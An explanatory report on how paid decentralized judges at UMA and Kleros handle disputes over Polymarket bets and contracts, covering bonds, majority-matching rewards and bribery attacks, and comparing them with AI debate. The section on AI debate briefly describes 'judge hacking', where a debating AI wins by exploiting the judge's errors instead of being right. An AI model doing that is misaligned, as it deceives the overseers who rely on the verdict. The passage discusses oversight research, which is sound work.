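# Evidence from decentralized dispute resolution on how judges handle adversarial arguments

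## The basic ideas behind paid dispute resolution and AI debate

Decentralized dispute resolution settles disagreements online by paying strangers, who are not appointed by any court or company, to vote on the answer. Its two main systems are UMA, which settles bets on world events, and Kleros, which handles a wider range of disputes, including insurance claims and online sales. AI debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that know more than the people supervising them, also depends on a judge who must choose between arguments from parties with a stake in the outcome.

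A bet on Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy's clothes shows the difficulty. In June 2025 he attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt. 404 Media reported that people had bet more than $160 million on whether he would wear a suit before July. The pictures were public, but there is no agreed definition of exactly what counts as a suit, and many of the people arguing over it stood to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

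Vague words cause the same trouble in more serious bets. Dina (2026) described a market that stalled over whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" peace, in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that traders disagreed over whether a quiet launch to a small group of testers counted as going "live". Both disputes were about what a word meant, so more evidence would not have settled them.

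### Prediction markets and their rules

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims on future events. If the market asks a Yes-or-No question, these claims are Yes shares and No shares. On Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share nothing once the outcome is final. The price therefore works as a rough probability. A trader who buys a Yes share for 30 cents gains 70 cents if the event happens and loses 30 cents if it does not, so the purchase makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance is above 30%.

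The final ruling records a fact but also determines who gets paid, so traders can profit from a wrong ruling. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this temptation. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the wrong answer trade near zero. Someone who buys 100,000 of them at 2 cents each spends $2,000, and collects $100,000 if the judges then rule for that answer.

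The judges apply the market's resolution rules, which define what counts as Yes or No and take precedence over the title. According to Polymarket, the rules specify the source of the answer, the date from which the market can resolve, and how to treat edge cases. If something happens that the rules don't cover, the company can add a note to them after trading has begun, called a clarification. A clarification must not change the fundamental intent of the question.

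### Why a blockchain needs an oracle

Polymarket's bets run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, can hold traders' money and pay it out when a fixed condition is met. Every computer in the network must be able to rerun such a program and get the same result, so the program can use only data already on the ledger and cannot fetch a news report or a photograph.

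A smart contract may be unable to settle a dispute even when it has all the relevant data. *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review written partly by Kleros staff, gives the example of Alice, who hires Bob to make a promotional video and finds the result poor, while Bob insists that he delivered what they had agreed. Even with the whole video on the blockchain, a smart contract could not determine whether it met the agreed aesthetic and functional specifications. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021) likewise write in *Kleros*, the project's own detailed description of its system, that smart contracts execute what programmers wrote but cannot make subjective judgments.

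An oracle is a system that gives a blockchain program answers about the outside world. The simplest kind is an automatic data feed. Polymarket uses one from the company Chainlink for bets on whether a price will rise or fall. The program compares an average price at the start of the period with one at the end, so the same observations always give the same result. A data feed cannot settle questions of interpretation, such as whether a jacket is part of a suit.

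For such questions, Liu and colleagues describe two other ways to get an answer. A company can read the evidence itself, as the exchange Kalshi does. This works for almost any question, but it takes staff attention in every market, and traders have to trust the company. Alternatively, the company can pay outsiders to report answers and check one another, as Polymarket does through UMA. This saves the company most of the work but lets people with a reason to lie take part.

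### UMA and Kleros

Both systems select and discipline their judges through tokens. A token is a tradable unit of ownership recorded on a blockchain. It can represent money, a Yes share in a market, or a right to vote. Holders of UMA's token or Kleros's token, PNK, can lock up, or "stake", their tokens for a chance to rule on disputes, which puts part of the stake at risk. Only judges need these tokens, so people who bring a case to Kleros do not have to own any PNK.

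Tying influence to tokens lets anyone buy influence, but Lesaege and colleagues defend this as protection against fake identities. If each anonymous account had one vote, the system would favor whoever opened the most accounts. When votes depend on tokens, a person gains nothing by splitting a fixed stake across a hundred accounts.

UMA is an optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a claim as true unless someone posts money to challenge it in time. One person proposes an answer and posts a bond, money they lose if the judges reject the claim. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond against it. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. The rest go to the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), a secret vote among people who have staked UMA tokens, where those with more staked tokens have more voting power. An answer wins if at least 65% of the staked tokens back it. UMA says the system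 can handle elections, sports results, weather and legal rulings, as long as there is credible public evidence that voters can check for themselves.

Kleros is closer to a court. The people who write a blockchain contract name Kleros as arbitrator in advance and choose a specialized court and the number of jurors. If the parties disagree, the contract holds the money while jurors are drawn at random from those who have staked PNK in that court. A larger stake gives a juror a better chance of being drawn. The jurors read the evidence and vote among fixed options, such as refunding the buyer or paying the seller. They may also refuse to arbitrate, for instance when the case involves something illegal. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, three jurors from a pool of almost 3,000 decide whether a website matches its contract. Kleros opened in 2018 and had completed more than 1,500 disputes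 by the time *Decentralized justice* appeared.

At UMA, any staker can vote on a challenged claim, while Kleros assigns each dispute to a few people who had chosen to serve in that court.

### Focal points

Both systems reward judges for agreeing with one another, because neither has an official who knows the right answers and can check the judges' work. The reason to expect true answers from this comes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two strangers must meet in New York tomorrow but cannot communicate. Any place and time will do if both choose it. The most common answer, as Lesaege and colleagues retell the example, is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is a better place to meet only because each stranger expects the other to think of it. A focal point, or Schelling point, is the answer people choose when each tries to match the others without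 communicating.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, applied the idea to questions of fact. In his proposed SchellingCoin, token holders vote in secret on a question such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Voters in the majority gain tokens, and those in the minority lose them. A voter who cannot confer with the others needs an answer that they will reach independently. The truth is the natural choice for a plain fact because each voter can look it up alone, whereas voters would have to coordinate to give the same false answer.

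That step from matching to truth rests on an assumption about the voters. Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, an essay with the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller, argues that it often fails. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would normally settle and save the cost of a ruling, so the disputes that reach judges tend to be those with no focal point. Where one does exist, it may be a convention such as splitting the difference, or a prejudice that voters expect one another to hold. Hochgürtel calls these "phony focal points". (The essay's version of the New York puzzle has people meeting at Times Square, which suggests how much a focal point depends on who is guessing.)

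Lesaege and colleagues concede that jurors will sometimes be wrong and that most situations offer no option that everybody would pick. They argue that some options still look more likely than others, and that jurors will vote for those. This may explain why votes converge, but not why they would converge on the right answer.

UMA's record weakens the claim that disputes rarely have an obvious answer. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they observed arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed it. A voter can judge such a case mostly by checking the date. Hochgürtel's objection is much stronger for markets like the one on Zelenskyy's suit, where voters have the same photographs but disagree about the word "suit".

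### Three standards for a correct ruling

People who call a ruling wrong may be judging it by any of three standards: whether it matches what happened, whether it follows from the written rules the parties accepted, or whether it matches what most judges say. A ruling that correctly names the winner of an undisputed election meets all three, but a ruling can also meet one standard and fail another.

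Someone who proposes an answer too early will lose the bond even if the answer proves correct, because the rules did not yet allow the market to resolve. The suit market raised a subtler conflict between truth and the rules. DL News quoted Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, who argued that the criteria depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not on a voter's own opinion. On that reading, a tailor's opinion would not count either. The market nevertheless resolved to No, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* recorded accusations of manipulation before and after that result.

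A majority can also vote for an answer that is both false and contrary to the rules. Liu and colleagues cite a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes when no qualifying agreement existed. Another participant challenged the proposal, but UMA's process accepted Yes.

Agreement with the majority is the only one of the three standards that UMA and Kleros can observe directly. The votes are on the blockchain, where a program can count them and pay the judges accordingly. To check a ruling against the facts, the program would need another source for those facts, which would make the vote unnecessary. Checking whether a ruling follows the rules is similarly difficult, because someone has to interpret the rules, and a second reader would only add another opinion. Liu and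 colleagues write that in these systems the winning vote "itself defines the protocol-correct outcome".

Jurors and voters still face some outside pressure. At Kleros, an appeal can overturn a jury's ruling, so jurors have reason to consider how people outside their panel would vote, although the final round is also decided by a count of votes. UMA relies on the price of its token. If holders voted for a plainly false result, the token should lose value, and the attackers would lose money because they hold so much of it. UMA aims to keep the price of 65% of the tokens above the profit from a false ruling. This is a target for the cost of corruption, which is what an attacker must spend or lose to force a wrong result. Liu and colleagues object that a fall in the token's price has no fixed relation to the attacker's gain in a particular market, and that it does nothing for the traders who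 lost money. They would add a second tier of trusted reviewers who could confiscate the stakes of voters who ruled incorrectly. Those reviewers would also have to interpret the rules.

The voting records have no answer key, so a high agreement rate (how often two judges give the same answer) could mean that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistake.

### AI debate and consultancy

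AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks one. It is meant to work because a judge who could not find the answer alone may still recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges choose correctly more often after debates than after consultancies, the opponent is a likely reason. Researchers can make this comparison when they use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, which gives them a measure of truth that UMA and Kleros lack. In actual use, however, debate would have to work on questions that nobody can readily check. A debater could then win by judge hacking, which means exploiting the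 judge's errors instead of being right, and the verdict alone would not reveal it.

### The parts of each system

UMA, Kleros and AI debate assign the roles in a dispute to different people, and they differ most in how they treat judges and appeals.

| | UMA, as Polymarket uses it | Kleros | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a dispute | Anyone who posts a bond against a proposed answer | Usually a party to a contract that names Kleros as arbitrator | Whoever wants the question answered |
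| Who argues | Anyone, in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord | The parties, and any outsider who submits evidence | Two AI systems with opposite answers |
| Who judges | Stakers of UMA tokens who choose to vote | Jurors from a random draw among PNK stakers | A person or a weaker AI model |
| How judges earn their pay | Staking rewards, with penalties for missing the vote or opposing the majority | Fees and other jurors' lost deposits, for votes that match the final ruling | No fixed scheme; experimenters can reward correct answers |
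| Who can appeal | Nobody, once the vote is final | A party that pays for a further round | Nobody, in the basic design |

UMA has no appeal, which matters to traders because resolution is permanent, as the help page *How Are Prediction Markets Resolved?* explains. Both token systems have loose rules on who may argue. Kleros, for example, accepts evidence from the disputing parties, jurors and any external agent.

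The separation between arguing and judging is even looser. At UMA, an interested party, meaning anyone who gains or loses by the ruling, can both argue and judge, since voters may own shares in the market they are voting on. Kleros draws jurors at random, which makes it harder for an interested party to get onto a particular jury, though a large enough stake improves the odds. The judge in an AI debate usually has nothing to gain or lose by the ruling, so errors are more likely to come from weak judgment or a persuasive debater than from a bet on the outcome.

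## How bonds and challenges decide which questions reach a vote

A Polymarket question reaches UMA's voters only when at least one person thinks a challenge is worth the risk of losing a bond.

### From a proposal to a vote

A proposer typically posts a $750 bond. If nobody challenges the proposed answer within two hours, the market resolves to it, and the proposer gets back the bond plus a reward. PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle*, a page in an independent handbook for traders, lists the reward as $2.

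A challenger posts a bond of the same size. According to Polymarket, the first challenge opens a new round in which someone can make a second proposal. If nobody challenges that proposal, the market resolves to it. If somebody does, UMA's token holders decide the market after 24 to 48 hours of debate on Discord and about 48 hours of voting. A disputed market takes four to six days in total to resolve.

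The first challenge also leads to a vote, but that vote decides only which side loses its bond. The original request stays open until the token holders rule on it, while the market's outcome depends on the replacement round. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that checks blockchain code for flaws, described this arrangement in an audit of UMA's newest contracts for Polymarket.

The loser forfeits the whole bond, but the winner receives only part of it. Polymarket describes that part as half. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives a slightly lower figure for the version of the oracle behind Polymarket's markets, which is half of what remains after a fixed fee. UMA keeps the rest. If the winner took everything, a dishonest proposer who expected a challenge could file one first from a second account and get all the money back. When the winner receives half, doing this costs the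 proposer $375.

### When a challenge pays

Suppose a trader will collect X dollars if a challenge succeeds and nothing if the proposed answer stands. The bond is B, and a successful challenger also collects a share s of the proposer's bond. If the judges side with the challenger with probability p, the challenge gains X + sB with probability p and loses B with probability 1 − p. On average it makes money when

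p(X + sB) > (1 − p)B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (X + (1 + s)B).

This threshold is a new calculation from the published bond terms, not a figure from UMA or Polymarket. The table applies it to a $750 bond, with the winner taking either half or a third of the loser's bond.

| Money riding on the ruling | Chance of winning needed if the winner takes half | Chance needed if the winner takes a third |
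|---|---|---|
| $0 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| $1,000 | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| $10,000 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| $100,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The probability here is the chance that voters will agree with the challenger, which may differ from the chance that the proposed answer is wrong. A trader with $100,000 at stake could believe the answer is right and still profit, on average, from a challenge with a 1% chance of success. A bystander with no shares needs to be fairly sure of winning. UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024) acknowledges that people who lose in an ambiguous market have a strong incentive to dispute the outcome, though it adds that such disputes are often honest.

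A larger bond would discourage weak challenges, but mostly those from small traders. At $7,500, with the winner taking half of the loser's bond, the trader with $1,000 at stake would need a 61% chance of winning to break even, while the one with $100,000 would still need only about 7%. According to UMA's guidance, a high bond makes false proposals more expensive, but people who spot one may be unable to afford the challenge.

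The formula covers one challenge, but a trader may need to make two to change the market's outcome. If both votes go the same way, the second bond raises the threshold from 35% to 46% for the trader with $1,000 at stake, and from 0.7% to 1.5% for the one with $100,000. The formula also assumes that nobody else will challenge. A trader who expects someone else to do so can let that person take the risk. Locked-up money, hours spent arguing and a dislike of risk all make challenges less attractive than they appear in the table. So does the possibility of a "too early" ruling, which keeps the market open without paying the trader X.

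Continued trading, by contrast, can encourage challenges. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Cong and colleagues (2026) assembled records of Polymarket's trades and rulings and found that trading usually continues after a challenge. In 66% of the contested markets they examined, the next trade came within three hours. A challenge that makes the outcome look uncertain could raise the price of the losing shares, which the challenger could then sell before the vote.

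### The NASCAR market

A July 2025 market on a NASCAR race produced dozens of challenges even though everyone soon agreed on who had won. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that Denny Hamlin crossed the line first at 6:58 p.m. and that one minute later a trader known as GeopoliticsWizard posted 40 proposals, one for each driver's Yes-or-No contract. NASCAR confirmed Hamlin's win at 8:26, after its usual post-race inspection of the cars. At 8:27, other users challenged all 40 proposals because the trader had not waited for the inspection.

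The two sides posted $60,000 in bonds over a market with about $10,000 in trading. UMA's voters unanimously ruled that the proposals were too early, and the trader lost about $30,000. PolymarketGuide's *The Wizard Chronicles* gives somewhat different figures. It counts 43 contracts and says GeopoliticsWizard proposed answers for 38 of them and another user for five. By that count, the two proposers risked $32,250 to earn $215 in rewards.

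The challengers had almost nothing to gain from the market, since a delay of a few days could not change who had won the race. They could, however, profit from the bonds. CryptoSlate reported that the winning side would collect $40,000 and UMA would keep $20,000. If the challengers won, that would leave them a profit of $250 on each $750 bond, or $10,000 in total, about as much as people had traded in the whole market. (A fixed fee of $250 within each bond would produce this split.) The challenges needed a 75% chance of success to break even, and UMA's past practice may have made the challengers confident of that.

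The two sides also disagreed about what the rules meant. The rules named information from NASCAR as the main source, and the leaderboard already showed Hamlin in first place without any caveat. PolymarketGuide's *The Rules Did Not Require Waiting* describes several longtime UMA members who sided with the proposer and accused UMA of adding a requirement. PolymarketGuide's *Preserving Oracle Integrity* presents their opponents' case that a ruling must match the final result, and that accepting provisional results would give attackers a new way to cheat. The opponents also expected proposers to find out how NASCAR determines a winner. Voters may therefore have to decide which announcement counts before they can judge whether a proposal came "too early".

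Two days after the race, Polymarket opened markets on the next one with rules that explicitly required waiting for the inspection. It refused to refund the lost bonds, according to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket's Response*. UMA began work on a new version of the oracle that would give Polymarket more control over who could propose.

### Who may propose now

Since September 2025, UMA has let Polymarket restrict proposals in a given market to a list of approved addresses, though anyone may still challenge a proposal. Polymarket's help page still says that anyone can propose, but PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* reports that most Polymarket markets now use the list.

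Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, maintains the whitelist of proposers. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Newcomers can qualify by proposing answers in markets that do not use the list. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first version was stricter and had 37 addresses, including some belonging to Risk Labs and Polymarket employees. By November 2025, the list had 177 addresses.

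UMA had evidence that a small group was both active and accurate. In the three months before the change, the addresses on the first list had made 96% of all proposals. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* gives their accuracy as 99.7%, against 85.8% for everyone else. At 85.8% accuracy, an inexperienced proposer was likely to lose money. If every wrong answer is successfully challenged, a proposer who posts a $750 bond and whose only income is the $2 reward has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even. At 95% accuracy, the same proposer would lose about $36 per proposal.

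UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month under the list. It compared that month with the previous August, so some of the drop could reflect a different mix of markets. A large fall is still plausible because the list excluded the people who had made the most mistakes. Critics quoted by The Block objected that the change concentrated power and that clearer rules would prevent disputes more effectively.

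The managed version gives operators powers beyond choosing proposers. UMA's *UMIP-189*, the proposal that created this version, lets designated managers change the bond and the length of the challenge window before anyone proposes an answer. Polymarket and Risk Labs must both approve any upgrade to the program. OpenZeppelin found that in the newest contracts, an unchallenged answer becomes final only when a trusted operator settles the request, and the operator has no deadline for doing so. If a market gets stuck, Polymarket's administrators can resolve it themselves.

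### What the voting record contains

Challenges are rare, though counts of them vary widely. Jia and colleagues found 4,334 challenges against 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026, a rate of about 0.2%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among 140,582 in Polymarket's own database. The two studies stopped at different dates, and the first counted challenges to proposals while the second counted disputed events.

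| Source | What it counted | End of period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Polymarket events with a recorded dispute | October 2025 | 558 |
| Jia and colleagues, earlier data | Markets with at least one challenge | March 2026 | 2,358 |
| Liu and colleagues | UMA votes | May 2026 | 3,323 |
| Jia and colleagues, later data | Individual challenges | August 2026 | 4,334 |

The count depends heavily on whether it covers events, contracts or votes. The NASCAR race alone involved about 40 contracts, each with its own challenge and vote. A market that traders challenge twice also adds two challenges and two votes. UMA serves customers besides Polymarket, so a count of UMA votes can include disputes that a search of Polymarket's database would miss. Part of the difference also comes from growth, since Polymarket was adding markets quickly throughout this period.

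The challenge rate was once much higher. In September 2024, UMA reported that 1.67% of about 22,000 answers had led to a dispute, or roughly 370 cases. The list of approved proposers and the growing number of routine markets on sports scores and prices may both have contributed to the fall since then.

Liu and colleagues sorted the 3,323 votes by result. Voters ruled "too early" in 1,792 cases (53.9%), Yes in 823 (24.8%) and No in 640 (19.3%). The other 68 (2.0%) ended as "unknown", which on Polymarket pays 50 cents per share on either side. The challenger normally wins when the ruling is "too early", so challengers won at least half of these votes. The Yes and No totals do not show who won, because that depends on which answer the proposer gave.

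Premature proposals may once have made up an even larger share of disputes. PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist Address Standards*, written before the restriction on proposers took effect, put them at over 80%. That figure and the one from Liu and colleagues may cover different periods or different sets of markets, so the gap between them does not reliably measure change.

### Can anyone predict a dispute from the rules?

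Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which markets would be disputed, since vague rules seem an obvious cause of disputes. They gave four models the text of each market's rules, some dates and twelve worked examples. The test set had 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 57% accuracy. It flagged only about a third of the disputed events, and 63% of the events it flagged were disputed. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 54%, Qwen-Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes arise mainly from outside developments, such as conflicting reports or late official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive.

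The test supports only the narrower conclusion that these models could not forecast disputes well from the rules alone. GPT-4o's result suggests that they missed something useful. Its score of 40% on 1,098 events is too far below half to be bad luck, and reversing all of its answers would have given 60%, better than the best model. Something in the text or the dates was therefore related to disputes, but GPT-4o used it to predict the opposite outcome.

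Vague wording would also be hard to detect in this way. Many disputes begin because someone proposes an answer too soon, which depends at least as much on the proposer's patience as on the rules. A vague word also causes trouble only if what happens is a borderline case. If Zelenskyy had worn a T-shirt until July, the same question about a suit would probably not have been disputed. The models also did not include the amount of money bet on each market, which the challenge calculation suggests matters a great deal.

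The balanced test makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. Only about 0.4% of events in Polymarket's database were disputed. If Claude made errors at the same rate there, fewer than one in a hundred of the markets it flagged would be disputed. A platform could still use such a model to find rules worth rewriting, but it would have to review many false alarms.

### Why the record cannot give UMA's overall accuracy

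The questions that reach UMA's voters are not a random sample of the questions people ask. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described the same problem for courts in 1984. Parties who expect the same verdict tend to settle, so trial results are a poor guide to the cases that never went to trial.

UMA selects cases differently, because a proposer and a challenger do not negotiate a settlement. A question reaches the voters when someone notices the proposal in time, can afford the bond and expects to gain by challenging. Challenges are therefore more likely in markets with large sums at stake, but also over simple timing errors, which earn the challenger an easy reward. A high rate of correct votes could reflect many easy cases about dates, in which case it would be weak evidence of how voters handle ambiguous wording.

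Unchallenged answers can also be wrong, and those errors would not appear in any record of votes. CryptoSlate reported that a baseball market in July 2025 paid out on the wrong team after nobody challenged the proposal. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute, and promised refunds.

Even a low error rate among unchallenged answers could produce more wrong results than the votes do. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 proposals go to a vote and the voters get 20 of them wrong. If one in a thousand unchallenged answers is wrong, that adds about 100 more errors. To measure UMA's overall accuracy, researchers would have to draw a random sample of all resolved markets, nearly all of them unchallenged, and check each answer against the market's rules.

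## Paying judges to agree with the majority

UMA and Kleros pay judges for voting with the final majority. The payment does not depend directly on whether that majority is right, so a judge who wants the money has to predict how others will vote.

### Which vote pays best

Suppose a judge must choose between answers A and B. A vote for the winning answer earns r tokens, and a vote for the losing answer costs d tokens. Let q be the judge's estimate of the chance that A will win, and assume that one vote will not change the result. On average, the two votes are worth:

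Voting A: qr − (1 − q)d

Voting B: (1 − q)r − qd

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (2q − 1)(r + d), which is positive exactly when q is above one half. A judge who maximizes pay therefore votes for whichever answer is more likely to win. The judge's own belief about A is not in the formula, so it matters only if the judge treats it as a clue to what others will think.

For example, let r and d both be 10 tokens. A judge is 90% sure that A is right but thinks B has a 60% chance of winning. Voting B is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 tokens on average, and voting A is worth −2. An honest vote therefore costs this judge 4 tokens, which some people would accept. If r and d were both 100 tokens, it would cost 40. Larger rewards and penalties may make judges more careful, but they also make dissent more expensive.

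A judge who is paid to agree with the majority can easily have a reason to vote against their own view when they notice something that others may miss. In 2018 Kleros ran a pilot called "Doges on Trial", in which jurors decided whether images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of a popular internet joke. Doge was also the title of the chief magistrate of Venice. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* points out that a juror who knew this might think a portrait of Doge Leonardo Loredan qualified, yet vote against it because the other jurors might not know.

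In a small panel, one vote can decide the result, but a juror's pay still doesn't depend on which side the juror believes is right. Suppose there are three jurors and no appeal. If the other two disagree, the third juror is in the majority with either vote. The third juror's choice affects their pay only when the other two agree, so the best vote is again the one the other two are more likely to agree on.

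Kleros's actual payments are more complicated, because the jurors in each round who voted for the final winner divide the fees and the deposits that the others lost. Lesaege and colleagues describe a "lone voice of reason" effect, in which a juror outvoted two to one collects everything if an appeal reverses the decision. With a fee of 5 tokens per juror and a deposit of 10, that juror receives 35 tokens, compared with 5 for each juror on a unanimous panel whose decision matches the final ruling. With these amounts, a juror who expects the other two to vote for B should vote for A if the chance of a final ruling for A is above 25%. This gives jurors a reason to dissent, but only if they think a later panel is likely enough to agree with them.

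### Paying jurors to read the evidence

Paying jurors to match the majority is also supposed to discourage guessing. Lesaege and colleagues model a panel in which each careful juror has a given chance of finding the winning answer. With three jurors, an 80% chance, and the same fee and deposit, a careful juror earns an average of 4.88 tokens before subtracting the value of their effort, while a juror who flips a coin loses an average of 0.70. But if 60% of cases end the same way, a juror who always votes that way earns an average of 1.16 tokens without reading anything. If reading takes effort worth 4 tokens, the careful juror is left with less, at 0.88.

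Kleros checked the strategy of always voting "not doge" against the pilot, where about 70% of votes were for that option. A juror who followed it would have lost 48.9 more deposits than they gained. Most cases were unanimous, so there were few lost deposits to collect from other jurors. The calculation left out the fees jurors also earned, which makes the strategy look somewhat worse than it was.

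### Why designers expect the truth to win

A judge earns the most by voting for whichever side they expect to win. Everyone voting for A is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by changing only their own vote, and so is everyone voting for B. Designers rely on the truth being the focal point, the answer judges expect each other to choose, so that they settle on the equilibrium in which it wins.

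A voting program that pays judges to agree with the majority cannot check whether the majority is honest. The Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) compares two votes that B wins with 80%. In one, B is true, and the 20% who voted for A are attackers or took bribes. In the other, A is true, and the 80% who voted for B are attackers or took bribes. The program receives the same votes and makes the same payments in both cases, so "between truth and lies, the protocol is precisely symmetrical".

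Even supporters make only limited claims about the focal point. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal written with Kleros in mind, says that the truth will "often" be a focal point. It predicts that honest jurors will sometimes reach the wrong answer on hard questions, meaning one that an honest majority would not ultimately choose.

### Why the votes are secret

Both systems can hide votes until voting closes, because a judge who sees an early majority can copy it without reading the evidence. Copied votes add no information to the early ones. In Kleros's version, a juror submits a scrambled code computed from the vote, a random value and the juror's account address. After voting closes, the juror reveals the vote and the random value, and the program checks that they produce the same code. This keeps the vote secret during voting and prevents the juror from changing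 it after the deadline.

This protects jurors who want to keep their votes secret, but it cannot stop jurors from revealing their own. A juror could publish the random value, or sign a contract that destroys a deposit if they don't vote as promised. In the discussion following Jon's *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, Buterin replied that some voting systems prevent people from proving how they voted, though these systems depend on a group of trusted servers.

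Votes in the pilot were public as soon as jurors cast them, so Kleros could test whether jurors copied earlier votes. It examined 26 rounds in which jurors disagreed. Of the 35 votes for the losing side, 11 came after the other side already had a majority. A random order would have produced about 13 on average, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

However, the test excluded unanimous rounds, so it would miss any round in which the other two jurors copied the first vote. Kleros' *Dispute Revolution*, a handbook on the project, reports that 155 of the pilot's 189 voting sessions were unanimous. The result is therefore weak evidence that jurors voted independently.

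### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

When judges are paid for matching the majority, an attacker can exploit this by offering a bribe that the attacker owes only if the attack fails. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward for matching the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose the true answer is No, and voters earn 10 tokens for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants Yes to win locks tokens in a smart contract that pays each Yes voter 11 tokens if No wins and nothing if Yes wins.

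| | You vote No | You vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No wins | 10 | 11, from the attacker |
| Yes wins | 0 | 10 |

Voting Yes pays more in both rows. Even a voter who is certain the attack will fail should vote Yes, because the attacker then pays 11. If enough voters follow this reasoning, Yes wins and the attacker gets the money back. The attack can work without voters believing anything false about the question or about one another.

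Penalties make the attack harder to finance because the attacker needs more money to make the promised bribe believable. If a losing vote also costs 10 tokens, the bribe has to exceed 20. With 101 voters, a failed attack could leave the attacker owing 21 tokens each to as many as 50 people, or 1,050 in total. Buterin therefore favors large deposits, especially if close votes put more of the deposit at risk. The attacker would still pay nothing if the attack succeeded.

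The table leaves out the case in which a single vote decides the result. In the discussion under DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a reader questioned whether voting with the briber is always the better choice. Suppose there are no penalties, and 51 people vote No while 50 vote Yes. The attacker owes the Yes voters 11 tokens each, or 550 in total, and the No voters earn 10 each. A No voter who switched would make Yes win and still earn 10, so nobody gains by switching.

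Voters would benefit from arranging such a split, but Buterin doubts they could maintain it. Each would rather vote Yes, and anonymous people voting in secret cannot easily agree on who must vote No.

### Appeals, larger panels and counter-bribes

Kleros relies mainly on appeals to defend against bribery. Each appeal brings in a larger panel of jurors whom the attacker cannot identify in advance. The final ruling determines everyone's pay, so bribing the first panel achieves little if a later panel reverses its ruling. Buterin discusses a similar defense, in which each round of voting decides who should have earned rewards in the round before. He warns that if voters expect a future round to be corrupt, they have reason to cooperate with the attacker now.

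The lone-voice effect also raises the price of bribing a panel. If everyone else on a panel of 31 accepts the bribe, a juror who refuses could win 30 deposits after a successful appeal. To outbid that, the attacker would have to promise each juror about 30 deposits, or 930 in total. For a panel of 63, the total would be 3,906. But according to the Kleros handbook, the attacker can get around this cost by offering the bribe only to jurors in the round that turns out to be decisive.

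The other side could also offer a bribe. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an auction in which only the losing side pays, because each side promises money to those who vote for it and lose. Suppose the normal reward is 10 tokens, one side offers 30 and the other offers 20. Voters are then indifferent between the answers when the higher bidder has a two-in-three chance of winning. That probability depends on the bribes and the reward, but not on which answer is true.

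Counter-bribes therefore protect the correct answer only when its supporters have enough money to lock up. A trader with a large position might have enough, but a thousand traders with small losses would each prefer that someone else take the risk. A reply to the post cites the fight between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum as a possible precedent from outside cryptocurrency, since both sides reportedly made offers of this kind to shareholders.

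Jurors may also refuse bribes. In the Kleros pilot, some submitters wrote offers of payment into their images, but few jurors accepted. Kleros suggests that jurors did not trust anonymous strangers to pay. Attackers then tried the p + epsilon bribe with smart contracts that guaranteed payment, and Kleros reports that the pilot showed "a fair amount of resistance". The stakes were low and the typical session had about 18 depositing accounts, so this is weak evidence about a market worth millions. Buterin allowed that such systems may work in practice because enough people are honest, even if the theory is unsound.

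### Whether guessing the majority counts as judging

Even without a bribe, honest voters can converge on a false focal point or find none. In June 2026, Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller argued that appealing to fairness does not solve this problem, because the parties usually disagree about what is fair. They also object to the process. In their view, a juror at Kleros or a voter at UMA is predicting which answer will get the most votes, even when that answer is right, whereas an arbitrator has to decide which answer the facts and the rules best support and give reasons.

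The objection matters legally because the 1958 New York Convention makes arbitral awards enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. Kleros maintains that its rulings can qualify as arbitral awards, but the essay argues that they cannot.

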